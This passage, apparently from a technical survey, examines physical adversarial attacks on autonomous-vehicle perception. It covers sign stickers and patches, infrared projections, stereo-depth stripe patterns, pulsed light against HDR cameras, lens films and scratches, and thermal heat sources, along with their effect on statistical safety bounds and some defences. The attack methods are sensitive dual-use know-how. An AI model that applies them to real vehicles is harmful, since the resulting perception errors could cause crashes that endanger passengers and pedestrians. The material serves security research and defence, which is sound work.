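Coverage is an average over runs, so rare attacks barely affect it. Suppose the bound γ covers 95% of ordinary trips, an attacker interferes with one trip in 1,000, and every attack pushes the error past γ. Coverage over all trips is then 0.999 × 95%, or about 94.9%, but coverage on attacked trips is zero, so the guarantee does not protect passengers on those trips.

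With a stricter target, rare attacks matter even to the average failure rate. If α is 0.00001, at most one in 100,000 ordinary trips exceeds the bound. Attacks on one trip in 1,000 then raise the failure rate to about 101 times the target and account for about 99% of all failures, compared with about 2% at α = 5%. Reducing ordinary errors therefore increases the share of the remaining failures that comes from attacks.

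### Why more calibration runs do not help

A finite bound at α = 0.00001 requires at least 1/α − 1 = 99,999 calibration runs, all of which can be free of attacks. If attackers interfered with one trip in a million, there would be a 90% chance that the data contained no attack, even if the recording vehicles were as exposed as any others.

The number of runs doesn't appear in the inequality above. A designer who collects more runs learns more about P but nothing about Q.

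Including one attacked run in the data would not help much either. With 1,000 runs and α = 5%, the 49 largest errors already lie above γ. A single attacked run would join them and move γ by at most one place in the ranking. This is intended, because the method looks for a limit that most errors stay within, and a few extreme errors shouldn't determine it.

Dean and colleagues see a wider mismatch between statistics and control, because the bounds they need are "worst case, not average case". One compromise is conditional value at risk, which averages the losses over some worst fraction of cases and so reflects the size of rare errors as well as their frequency. They note that it requires billions of samples to guarantee a reliability of 99.999%. Conformal prediction needs only 99,999 runs because it limits how often the error exceeds γ, not by how much. If those billions of samples came from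 ordinary driving, the resulting guarantee would not cover an attacker either.

### Three routes past the bound

In the earlier notation, the state x produces the observation z = q(x), and the perception map returns the estimate p(z). An attacker who can't modify p has three ways to cause an error larger than γ.

An attacker can break the bound without tampering by choosing rare natural conditions. Suppose γ is 0.5 m, and low sun occurs in 2% of ordinary runs, always causes an error of more than 1 m, and is the only cause of errors that large. The bound can still be valid, since it permits failures in 5% of runs. But someone who arranges for the car to meet an obstacle when the sun is low reduces coverage to zero with genuine images. Errors above 1 m have a probability of 2% under P and 100% under Q, so the total variation distance is 0.98.

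The slope-based bound of Dean and colleagues holds at every point in the measured region, so it covers an attacker who only picks the worst position within that region. Their model assumes that the image depends only on the state, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who picks the worst light. More data can help against this kind of attack if the designer thinks of low sun beforehand and calibrates a separate bound for it.

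The attacker can also change how a state looks to the sensor, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or painting on the road. This replaces q with a different function q′. The camera still records the scene correctly, but the same state now produces an image unlike any in the calibration data. The slope-based bound doesn't cover this attack either.

An attacker can feed the sensor a signal unrelated to the scene, for example by firing pulses of light into a lidar's receiver. In the extreme case, the attacker chooses the entire observation a, and the perception error becomes p(a) − Cx, where p is the perception map and Cx is the true value of what it estimates. Only the range of values that p can return then limits the error. If p returns distances between 0 and 150 m and an obstacle is 10 m away, the error can reach 140 m. Real attackers usually control only part of the signal, and the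 rest still depends on the scene.

### Dangerous errors with good scores

Engineers judge perception software by ranking its errors and by average scores, and both can look good when the car is about to crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that score as well as possible and still make a simulated car break a driving rule, in this case by colliding. They altered the list of surrounding cars that perception passes to the planner (the software that chooses the car's path) and did not tamper with any sensor.

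They tested two planners in five scenarios in the CARLA simulator. They measured ordinary errors by running BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data, on the public driving dataset nuScenes. They then trained a small neural network, the error model, to imitate the detector's missed detections and position errors. Before the attack, they adjusted the system until 100 random samples from this model caused no collision in any scenario. This is a modest test, because zero collisions in 100 samples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

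The search began with a crude error. For each surrounding car, the researchers deleted it from the planner's input for the whole run. If this caused a collision, they looked for the shortest gap in detection that still did. A random search then restored as many detections as possible, with small errors in position and orientation, and kept a change only if the score rose and the collision still happened. One version of the search maximised the nuScenes detection score, which combines detection accuracy with errors in position, orientation and similar quantities. The other maximised a variant that also penalises the longest continuous gap in detection. The second version gave these results:

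| Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in its lane | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Turning right | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Turning left | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |

All five error sequences led to a planning failure. In the left turn, one missed detection out of 384 and small errors in the rest were enough. Across both versions of the search, most attacks scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on nuScenes. The errors were concentrated when the car was close to another vehicle, and vehicles that played no part in the collision generally had no errors.

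Under the error model, the attacks also had high likelihoods, between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those for real error sequences from nuScenes. This doesn't mean that such crashes are common, because any one exact sequence has a negligible chance of occurring. The risk depends on the total probability of all the harmful sequences, which Sadeghi and colleagues could not compute. When they added random changes to the attacks, the collisions soon disappeared while the likelihoods stayed high, so the harmful sequences seem to be fairly isolated. They conclude that they can neither show nor rule out that the total probability exceeds a given safety threshold.

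An attacker could use even an improbable sequence, but would have to produce it through the car's sensors, with the right errors at the right moments. The study doesn't test whether anyone can do this. It may be difficult, since small random changes often prevent the collision.

The study is strong evidence against using average error to measure safety. An average over all vehicles and moments gives little weight to the few detections that determine whether there is a collision, so two error sequences with nearly the same score can have opposite outcomes. The study isn't evidence against worst-case proofs, because a proof that covers every sequence of errors within γ holds regardless of when the errors occur. But neither planner came with such a proof, and a numerical γ doesn't cover missed detections anyway. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a better score for perception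 errors, which rates each error by the largest harm it does to the planner's evaluation of any candidate action.

### If attacks are rare

Most cars will probably never be attacked, whereas ordinary perception errors happen every day. A bound that prevents ordinary accidents is still worth having, even if it fails under attack.

This is right, and it can be made precise. Let a be the fraction of trips that attackers interfere with. Even if every attack succeeds, the probability that the error exceeds γ on a randomly chosen trip is at most

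α + a

With α = 0.00001 and attacks on one trip in a million, this comes to 11 trips in a million. The result requires only that trips without an attack be exchangeable with the calibration runs and that a be no larger than assumed. If the rest of the proof also holds, the same figure limits the fraction of trips on which the car leaves the safe set. So the reply establishes a guarantee for ordinary trips and, given a limit on a, for the average trip, but not for an attacked trip.

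The limit on *a* must also come from outside the calibration data. Past frequency is a weaker guide than for fog, because *a* can rise quickly once someone publishes a cheap method. Attacks may also cluster in one place, since a sticker at a junction can affect every car of the same model that passes it. In a fleet that makes a million trips a day, a rate of one attacked trip in a million over a year could mean one car each day, or 365 cars at the same junction on one day.

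## Patches and other alterations to road signs

A *patch* is a printed or painted pattern confined to one area of a road sign. It has to keep working despite printing errors and changes in distance, angle and light, so attackers design it to work on average over many such conditions.

### How a patch is designed

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, find the pattern by solving an optimisation problem. With z for an image and p for the perception map, as before, the problem is to choose the pattern δ that minimises

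E[ J( p(zᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ] + λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the change in colour at each pixel.
- M is a mask, equal to 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 elsewhere, so M·δ is the pattern confined to that area.
- zᵢ is an image of the sign, drawn at random from photographs taken under varied conditions and from artificially altered copies.
- Tᵢ shifts, scales and turns the pattern to match the way the sign appears in zᵢ.
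- y* is the label that the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign.
- J is a loss, a number that gets smaller as the output of p gets closer to y*.
- E is the expectation, meaning the average over all the images zᵢ.
- ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A large λ gives a fainter pattern.
- NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

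The first term gives the method its usual name, *expectation over transformation*. A pattern optimised for a single photograph may stop working when the camera moves. Averaging favours a pattern that works fairly well from nearly everywhere over one that works perfectly from a few places. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that defenders should not rely on physical sources of noise for protection, because the attacker can include them in the average. However, a pattern with a good average can still fail in some views.

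### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues tested a white-box attack on two classifiers, perception maps that assign a label to a cropped picture of a sign. The classifiers correctly labeled 91% and 95.7% of ordinary test images.

Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. One classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 combinations of angle and distance tested, from 1.5 m to 12 m away. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 32 km/h and classified every tenth video frame. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of these frames, but it labelled an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame of the same drive. Stickers designed for a second classifier produced the intended label in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

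The researchers cropped the images by hand, which helped the attack. With partly random crops, the first classifier output the attack's intended label in 70% of cases and the second in 60%. They output a wrong label, intended or not, in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

A car also has to find the sign, using a *detector* that locates and labels objects in a whole image. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) summarises a dispute over whether altered signs can fool detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues then extended their method to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader in real driving conditions.

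### Tests on production cars

The largest test on commercial systems so far is much less favourable to the attacker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the US. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars with three published sticker attacks, RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' method) and the later SIB and FTE.

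The cars' software is secret, so the researchers designed each sticker using two publicly available detectors and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars. They drove past each sign three times at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver would need it.

The tests covered 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign. Attacks succeeded in all three runs for two combinations and failed in every run for the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on detectors not used to design the attacks. Even FTE, which had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars tested.

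Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars remember signs. To check, they showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right place:

| Car | Sign | Remembered after 60 s | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
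| C3 | speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and suppose an attack works in each stretch with probability x. To hide a sign it has to work in every stretch, but to make a false sign appear it has to work in only one:

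hiding: xᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of frames but 6.6% of approaches, and SIB succeeded in 87.1% of frames but 45.1% of approaches.

The formulas multiply probabilities, which assumes that the stretches are independent. But the same sticker in the same light may well work in all of them or in none, and a hiding attack would then succeed with a probability closer to x than to xᵐ.

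Memory also can't explain all the failures. C1 didn't remember signs, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the two successful attacks were against a car that did remember them. Each combination also had only three runs, and three failures out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 63%.

For a safety proof, the study is more worrying than the 6.67% figure alone, because nobody optimised these stickers against the cars themselves and two of them still worked every time. An attacker who knew a car's software could probably do better, and Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume such an attacker.

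### Edge patches and false signs

Two patch designs from late 2025 are meant to be less noticeable to people. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the patch to a narrow ring along the sign's edge, which leaves the symbol in the middle untouched. The ring takes up less than 10% of the image on average, and the optimisation keeps its colour and texture close to those of the sign.

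The attack targeted four classifiers with accuracies between 96.8% and 99.4% on ordinary signs. Its success rates on digitally altered images were 80% to 92%. The physical test used altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from 0.5 m to 1.5 m away, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The classifier used to design the attack misread 78.3% of the photographs, and the other three misread 43% to 52%. All four had read the unaltered prints correctly.

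A classifier that is correct about 98% of the time on ordinary signs can still be wrong most of the time on signs with altered edges. But the test used small prints at close range, and the prints were chosen because they had transferred best between classifiers. The attacks succeeded less often as the distance grew, and the test doesn't show how well the patches would work on a full-sized sign 30 m away.

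Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested at such distances but did the opposite, making detectors report signs that weren't there. They used a text-to-image model to create images that resemble street art or advertisements. An optimiser then adjusted each image until a detector labelled it as the chosen sign.

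They printed the images as 60 cm posters and filmed them from up to 30 m away, at several angles. On average, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The rates depended on light and on the type of sign:

| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues also drove two production cars past their posters, ten times in each set-up. The posters were meant to make one car display a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" sign, and 97% of the attempts succeeded. This high success rate fits the analysis of Wang and colleagues, because an appearing attack on a car that remembers signs has to work only briefly. Two cars are too few to establish how common the weakness is.

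In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the false stop sign was real, compared with 90% for a genuine stop sign. However, only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find such a poster odd.

### Signs altered by light

Attackers can change a sign's appearance by shining light on it, which leaves no mark. People may notice visible projections, so several research groups use near-infrared light, which people can't see but many camera sensors detect. Infrared filters would block it, but some carmakers leave them out because they cost money and make cameras worse in the dark.

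Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected infrared patterns onto signs. These patterns let an attacker choose which wrong label a classifier gives, whereas earlier attacks that reflected infrared lasers off signs could only cause a misreading. The researchers optimised the patterns to work despite changes in viewpoint, brightness, alignment and motion blur. The two classifiers they tested were 98.8% and 99.6% accurate on ordinary signs. In tests from a moving car at 10 km/h and 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the speed and the attacker's goal.

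*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 classifiers and detectors on signs with a spinning infrared display in front of them, at distances of 5 m to 20 m. Most read the stop sign correctly at 5 m but misread it in most or all frames at 15 m and beyond. In drive-by tests at up to 10 km/h, seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of frames, depending on the classifier and the run. With the display's lights off, almost every reading was correct.

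An attacker can therefore turn the display on for one car and off for the next. An inspector might find nothing wrong with the sign, and a designer who recorded calibration runs past it would collect ordinary data.

However, these attacks need dim light. Kühr and colleagues could not test in bright daylight because short camera exposures catch only part of the spinning pattern. Zimmer and colleagues worked at up to about 1,100 lux, a measure of brightness. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their sunny rooftop.

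An infrared filter is a simple defence. When Kühr and colleagues added one to the same camera, misreadings fell from 100% to zero. They also wrote a program that detects the colour traces of infrared light, which caught 55% to 99% of attacked images, depending on the set-up, with two false alarms in about 27,000 ordinary images. But an infrared filter doesn't block visible light, and a visible version of the display, showing a blue, cyan or magenta circle, made the tested model misread the stop sign in every frame at every distance.

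### What a wrong label does to a proof

A wrong label, unlike a wrong distance, has no size to compare with the bound γ. Speed limits are a partial exception because they are numbers. If a car could misread a 30 km/h sign as 50 km/h, a designer could treat this as an error of 20 km/h and make the car drive 20 km/h below every limit it reads. To allow for a missed stop sign in the same way, the car would have to stop at every junction.

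A proof that depends on signs therefore needs a different assumption. The simplest is that the car reads every sign correctly, in which case a single misreading voids the guarantee. Alternatively, the proof can assume that the car misreads each sign with probability at most r. The probability of at least one misreading over a trip with n signs is then at most n·r, which is 0.5% for r = 0.01% and n = 50.

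The value of r has to come from data, and engineers usually measure accuracy on single images. Suppose a perception map misreads 1% of ordinary images, and a car takes 100 images of a sign as it approaches. How likely is it that most or all of those readings are wrong?

If the errors were independent, the probability that all 100 readings are wrong would be 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. The probability that a majority are wrong would be less than 1 in 10⁷³, so a car that takes a majority vote would almost never misread a sign.

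But a 1% error rate per image doesn't imply that the errors are independent. Suppose that 1% of signs are so faded that the perception map misreads them in every image, and that it reads all other signs perfectly. The error rate per image is still 1%, but the probability of 100 wrong readings of the same sign is also 1%. As with distance estimates, errors on consecutive images tend to occur together.

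Neither calculation applies to an altered sign, because the 1% misreading rate is an average over ordinary signs. The rate for an altered sign could be anything up to 100%. At the 84.8% that Eykholt and colleagues measured, we would expect about 85 of 100 readings to be wrong, and the wrong label would win the vote. This outcome is likely when the attacker optimises over transformations, because the aim is to find a pattern whose effect persists as the view changes.

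Including a few altered signs in the test data would hardly change the measured rate, just as rare attacks barely affect coverage, so r needs a separate value for signs under attack. Experiments can show that this value is at least 84.8% for some sticker and classifier, but they can't give an upper limit, because someone may find a more effective sticker. An upper limit requires a proof covering every pattern of a given size, which certified patch defences aim to provide.

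### Repeated views, maps and patch detectors

Each way of combining a car's repeated views of a sign involves a trade-off. In the earlier example, with five stretches and an attack that works in half of them on average, a car that accepts any single detection will miss a hidden sign 3% of the time but accept a false one 97% of the time. If the car requires detections in at least three of the five stretches, both attacks succeed 50% of the time. If the attack works in 90% of stretches on average (x = 90%), hiding succeeds 99% of the time under the majority rule, compared with 59% if one detection is enough. Repeated views therefore help against weak attacks, but a majority vote makes strong attacks more reliable.

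A classifier can correct an earlier error as the car approaches the sign, though perhaps too late. Kühr and colleagues found that, with one small infrared display, a classifier misread a speed limit sign in every frame at 10 m, 15 m and 20 m, but in none at 5 m. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 5 m in about 0.4 seconds.

A map that lists signs could reveal a hidden stop sign or contradict a false one. Such a map can't be the reason attacks on production cars failed, because Wang and colleagues put up temporary signs that no map contained. They also checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign reading, and for 12 found no mention of a source other than the camera.

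Zimmer and colleagues point out that map data are often missing or out of date for new roads and construction zones. They also expect a car to brake if it reads a 20 km/h sign where its map gives 80 km/h, so an attacker could still slow it down. If the car followed the map instead, it would ignore genuine temporary limits. The map seems more useful for permanent stop signs. A car that stops whenever either its map or its camera shows a stop sign is safe from attacks that hide the sign, as long as the map is up to date. The safety proof then depends on the map, which a sticker on the sign can't change.

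Software that searches images for patches has had mixed results. Zimmer and colleagues built a detector for infrared patterns that scored up to 99% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Ma and colleagues tested three existing programs on their false signs, and 83%, 58% and 44% of the attacks still succeeded. The program that stopped the most attacks also cut detection of genuine signs to 4%, while the one that stopped the fewest left it at 97%. Another program compares an image's meaning with the label the sign detector assigns. It caught false signs without text but missed some with text, even when people might not be able to read the text.

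## Interference with cameras and depth estimation

Attacks on cameras can cause errors in measured distance as well as wrong labels. The distance errors can be compared directly with the error bound γ, unlike the wrong labels that altered road signs mostly cause, which have no magnitude. Some camera attacks add a pattern, a light or a heat source to the scene, and others change the camera's optics, for example by covering the lens.

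### How two cameras measure distance

A camera's lens focuses light onto a grid of pixels. Each pixel collects light for a short time, called the *exposure*, and a processor turns the readings into an image. The image records the direction of each object but not its distance, because a small object nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one far away.

A *stereo camera* recovers the distance by using two cameras side by side. Let f be the focal length (roughly the distance from lens to sensor, here measured in pixels) and B the *baseline*, the distance between the two cameras. A point at depth Z, and at a sideways distance X from the left camera, appears at fX/Z in the left image and at f(X − B)/Z in the right image. The difference between these two positions is the *disparity*, fB/Z. Therefore

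depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

Take a camera with f = 1,000 pixels and B = 12 cm, so that the depth in metres is 120 divided by the disparity in pixels. An error of half a pixel then has these effects:

| True depth | True disparity | Estimate if disparity is 0.5 pixels too small | Estimate if disparity is 0.5 pixels too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12 pixels | 10.4 m | 9.6 m |
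| 20 m | 6 pixels | 21.8 m | 18.5 m |
| 40 m | 3 pixels | 48.0 m | 34.3 m |

For a small disparity error δ, the depth error is about Z²δ/(fB), so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error. A disparity error of a given size also changes the depth more when it makes the obstacle look too far away than when it makes it look too close, and overestimating the distance is the more dangerous error for a car that has to brake.

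In the earlier braking example, γ was 0.5 m and the car had to brake by the time the obstacle was 40 m away. At that distance, this camera would meet the bound only if the disparity were correct to within 0.04 pixels. A realistic bound for a stereo camera therefore has to grow with distance.

### Why repeating patterns confuse the cameras

To find the disparity, the software has to work out which point in the right image corresponds to a given point in the left one. It tries a range of shifts along the same row and picks the one with the lowest matching cost, meaning the one at which the two images look most alike. Stripes look alike at several shifts. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

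C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the matching cost at pixel x for disparity d, s is the width of one repetition in pixels, and n is any whole number. Suppose the camera above looks at an obstacle 20 m away, with stripes that repeat every 2 pixels. The true disparity is 6 pixels, but 4 and 8 pixels match almost equally well, and they correspond to depths of 30 m and 15 m. For comparison, an ordinary matching error of 0.2 pixels would change the depth by about 0.7 m.

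In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) show that attackers can finely control the apparent depth of real obstacles using simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. They trace the weakness to pixel sampling and calibration in stereo cameras. With perfect stripes, several possible matches between the two images would tie exactly. In a real camera, the pixels sample the stripes at slightly different places in the two images, and calibration shifts the images again to line up their rows. These small differences can determine which match the system selects.

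The researchers tested two widely used classical matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch) and a model that combines stereo images with lidar (SGM-DDC). They also tested two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. The neural networks and the classical algorithms had similar weaknesses. On the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or up to 12 m closer than they were. To allow for a 20 m error, a car would have to start braking at an estimated distance of 60 m, instead of 40.5 m, every time it approached an obstacle.

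A repeated pattern alone doesn't always fool stereo depth estimation. *DepthVanish* reports that a patch with a plain repeated pattern, placed 7 m away, was estimated to be at 7.1 m. The result presumably depends on the matching software, the spacing of the pattern and how it falls on the pixels. Many earlier attacks on stereo depth were impractical outside a laboratory. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, criticise them for altering the two camera views separately, which is impossible with a single object that both cameras see.

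The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. They tested the attack in the CARLA simulator at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

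The attacker has to put a pattern on something in the camera's view but doesn't need to touch the car. A projected pattern works only while the projector is on, but a painted one could affect every car that passes. The driving test made an obstacle look too close. The more dangerous error, making an obstacle look 20 m too far away, was shown in tests of the camera, not in the driving test.

These errors also break the assumption behind the slope-based bound of Dean and colleagues, which is that the error changes gradually as the car moves. When the best match switches from one stripe to the next, the estimated depth jumps by metres. A designer who sampled positions on either side of the jump would measure a very steep slope, and one who missed the jump would get a bound that is too small.

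The University of Florida notes that ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same errors. Calibration runs that pass enough fences would include some of these errors, but an attacker can choose a pattern that produces a larger error than any fence in the data.

Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using similarity scores, which measure how well image regions match, to detect and suppress false depths. For neural networks, they changed the models. They tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle. However, when several matches are equally good, the scores don't show which one is right. If the software reports the depth as unknown, the safety proof needs a rule for that case, such as assuming the obstacle is at the nearest plausible distance.

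Attackers can also cause false matches with bright light alone. In *DoubleStar* (2021), strong lights produced glare in both images of a stereo camera. The software matched glare in one image with glare in the other and reported a nearby obstacle that did not exist.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one image. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. This technique, *temporal high dynamic range* (HDR), relies on the light staying about the same from one exposure to the next.

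Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, violate that assumption with a pulsed light. In their model, the camera outputs

H(X₁ + Q₁, …, Xₙ + Qₙ)

where Xᵢ is the ordinary reading in exposure i, Qᵢ is the light the attacker adds to it, and H is the merging software. A steady lamp adds light in proportion to the length of each exposure, so the exposures remain consistent with each other. Pulses may fall mostly within one exposure and miss another. The exposures then disagree about the scene, and the merged image can come out darker even though the attacker has added light.

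The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera and has to aim the light roughly at it, but doesn't need physical contact, knowledge of the merging software or exact synchronisation with the camera. The attack works only while the light reaches the camera, so normal images should return soon after the light stops.

In a laboratory, the researchers tested seven cameras, including a phone and two security cameras. They compared the attack with a steady light of the same measured brightness and with a light that flashed at random intervals. These comparisons help show whether the timing of the pulses matters or any bright light would have the same effect.

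During the attack, 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light. Compared with random flashing, the figures were 24.9% and 33.5%. The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does in the dark, in all ten attack trials, but in none of the ten trials with steady light or the ten with random flashing.

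Other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast in only part of the image. One camera that was not merging exposures also had many darkened frames, though few were darkened by 80% or more. Some of the effect may therefore come from bright flashes in general, not from merging exposures.

Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulations, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 m, and in daylight it changed the brightness of the image by less than about 8% even at the closest settings. For the phone, the median change in brightness also fell with distance, and at 8 m it was about a fifth of that at 2 m.

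Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the OpenPilot software. The device was in a parked car, with the light 3 m directly in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the area of the image containing a traffic cone was at least 50% darker. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter, with glare around them.

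Without the attack, OpenPilot displayed a green path on an empty road and a red path when an object was present. During the attack, it displayed neither path. This might mean that the software had lost track of the road, but the researchers saw only the display and do not claim that detection or planning failed. The car was parked, so the test also can't show how a moving car would respond.

The perception error here has no fixed size, because it depends on how the perception map processes a damaged image. The map may miss the cone or report it in the wrong place.

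As a defence, Domeke and colleagues check each exposure before merging and discard one whose brightness is abnormal. In 756 simulated night-time cases, the check always found the corrupted exposure and never rejected a clean one, but the attack always corrupted the longest of the three exposures. The median deviation in brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%, about a fifth of its original size. The unoptimised program took a median of 109 milliseconds per image, too slow for a camera that takes ten images a second. Cameras that capture their whole brightness range in a single exposure avoid the problem because they have no separate exposures to merge.

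### Films and scratches on the sensor

An attacker with physical access to a car can change what its sensors detect without adding any light. In *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, summarised in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), Calipari, Kühr and colleagues use a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle. Placing the film in front of a camera or lidar shifts the sensor's viewing direction away from the one used by the software.

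The researchers tested the attack in simulation, in a laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. A shift of 20° significantly impaired camera-based lane detection and lidar odometry, which estimates the vehicle's movement from successive scans. The researchers warn that such errors could steer a car into the opposite lane.

If an obstacle 40 m straight ahead appears 20° to one side, the sensor still measures its distance as about 40 m but places it 13.7 m to the side. Even at 10 m, the sideways error is 3.4 m, about the width of a lane. A bound on the distance to the obstacle might hold throughout, even though the car's perception system places the obstacle outside its path.

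The attacker needs access to the car only once, and the effect presumably lasts until someone removes the film. Because the shift is the same in every image, averaging over many images doesn't reduce it. The film only slightly affected the confidence scores of object detectors, so a monitor that checks for low confidence would probably miss the attack.

Calipari and colleagues propose detecting the film by the optical traces it leaves and by checking whether the perceived scene makes sense. Comparing camera and lidar data might reveal a film over one of the sensors. But if an attacker covered both with the same film, both sensors could give the same wrong direction.

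*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a lasting attack that uses a small, deliberate scratch on the front of a camera. The scratch does little until a bright light source is in view, then spreads the light into a streak that biases depth estimates. The attacker needs unattended access to the car only once and can be far away when the error occurs. Unlike a sticker on a road sign, which affects passing cars, the scratch affects one car wherever it goes.

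### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras form images from the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so they can detect pedestrians in darkness or fog. Several makers of autonomous vehicles use them alongside ordinary cameras. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three ways a heat source can mislead these cameras with radiation that people can't see. The attacker needs some knowledge of the camera, which manuals may provide, and a place for the heat source within the camera's view, such as the roadside or the back of another vehicle.

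One weakness is in the conversion of raw readings, which can have 16,000 or more levels, into an image with 256. Under some conditions this conversion is linear. Apart from a constant factor, a raw value I then becomes

255 × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

where I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest values in the image. Suppose the values in a scene run from 6,000 to 8,000, with a pedestrian at 7,400 against a background at 7,000. After conversion, the pedestrian is 51 levels brighter than the background. If a heat source raises the highest value to 16,000, the difference shrinks to about 10 levels, wherever in the image the pedestrian stands.

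Camera makers use nonlinear conversion to avoid this loss of contrast, but one common method becomes linear when temperatures in a scene vary widely. Bhupathiraju and colleagues estimate that this would happen in 19% to 32% of images in a public driving dataset, depending on the camera's settings.

In a stationary test at night, three object detectors found a pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the heat source. With it, they never found the pedestrian in images from two of the three cameras, and found the pedestrian at most 46% of the time in images from the third. The researchers had set one of the first two cameras, the FLIR Boson, to make the conversion linear.

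The second weakness is in recalibration, which thermal cameras typically do every few minutes by estimating a correction for each pixel. If a hot object stays in view during recalibration, the camera treats part of its heat as sensor noise. Once the object is gone, the camera keeps subtracting that heat, which leaves a dark shape in the image until the next recalibration. If the heat source is shaped like a person, detectors report the dark shape as a pedestrian. In the tests, the heat source had to be within 3 m of the camera, which might be possible while a car waits at a traffic light.

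The researchers also mounted the cameras on a car moving at 40 km/h. The ranges below cover the three detectors:

| Camera | Images in which detectors missed a real pedestrian | Images in which detectors reported a false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93% to 100% | at least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43% to 78% | at least 83.6% |
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |

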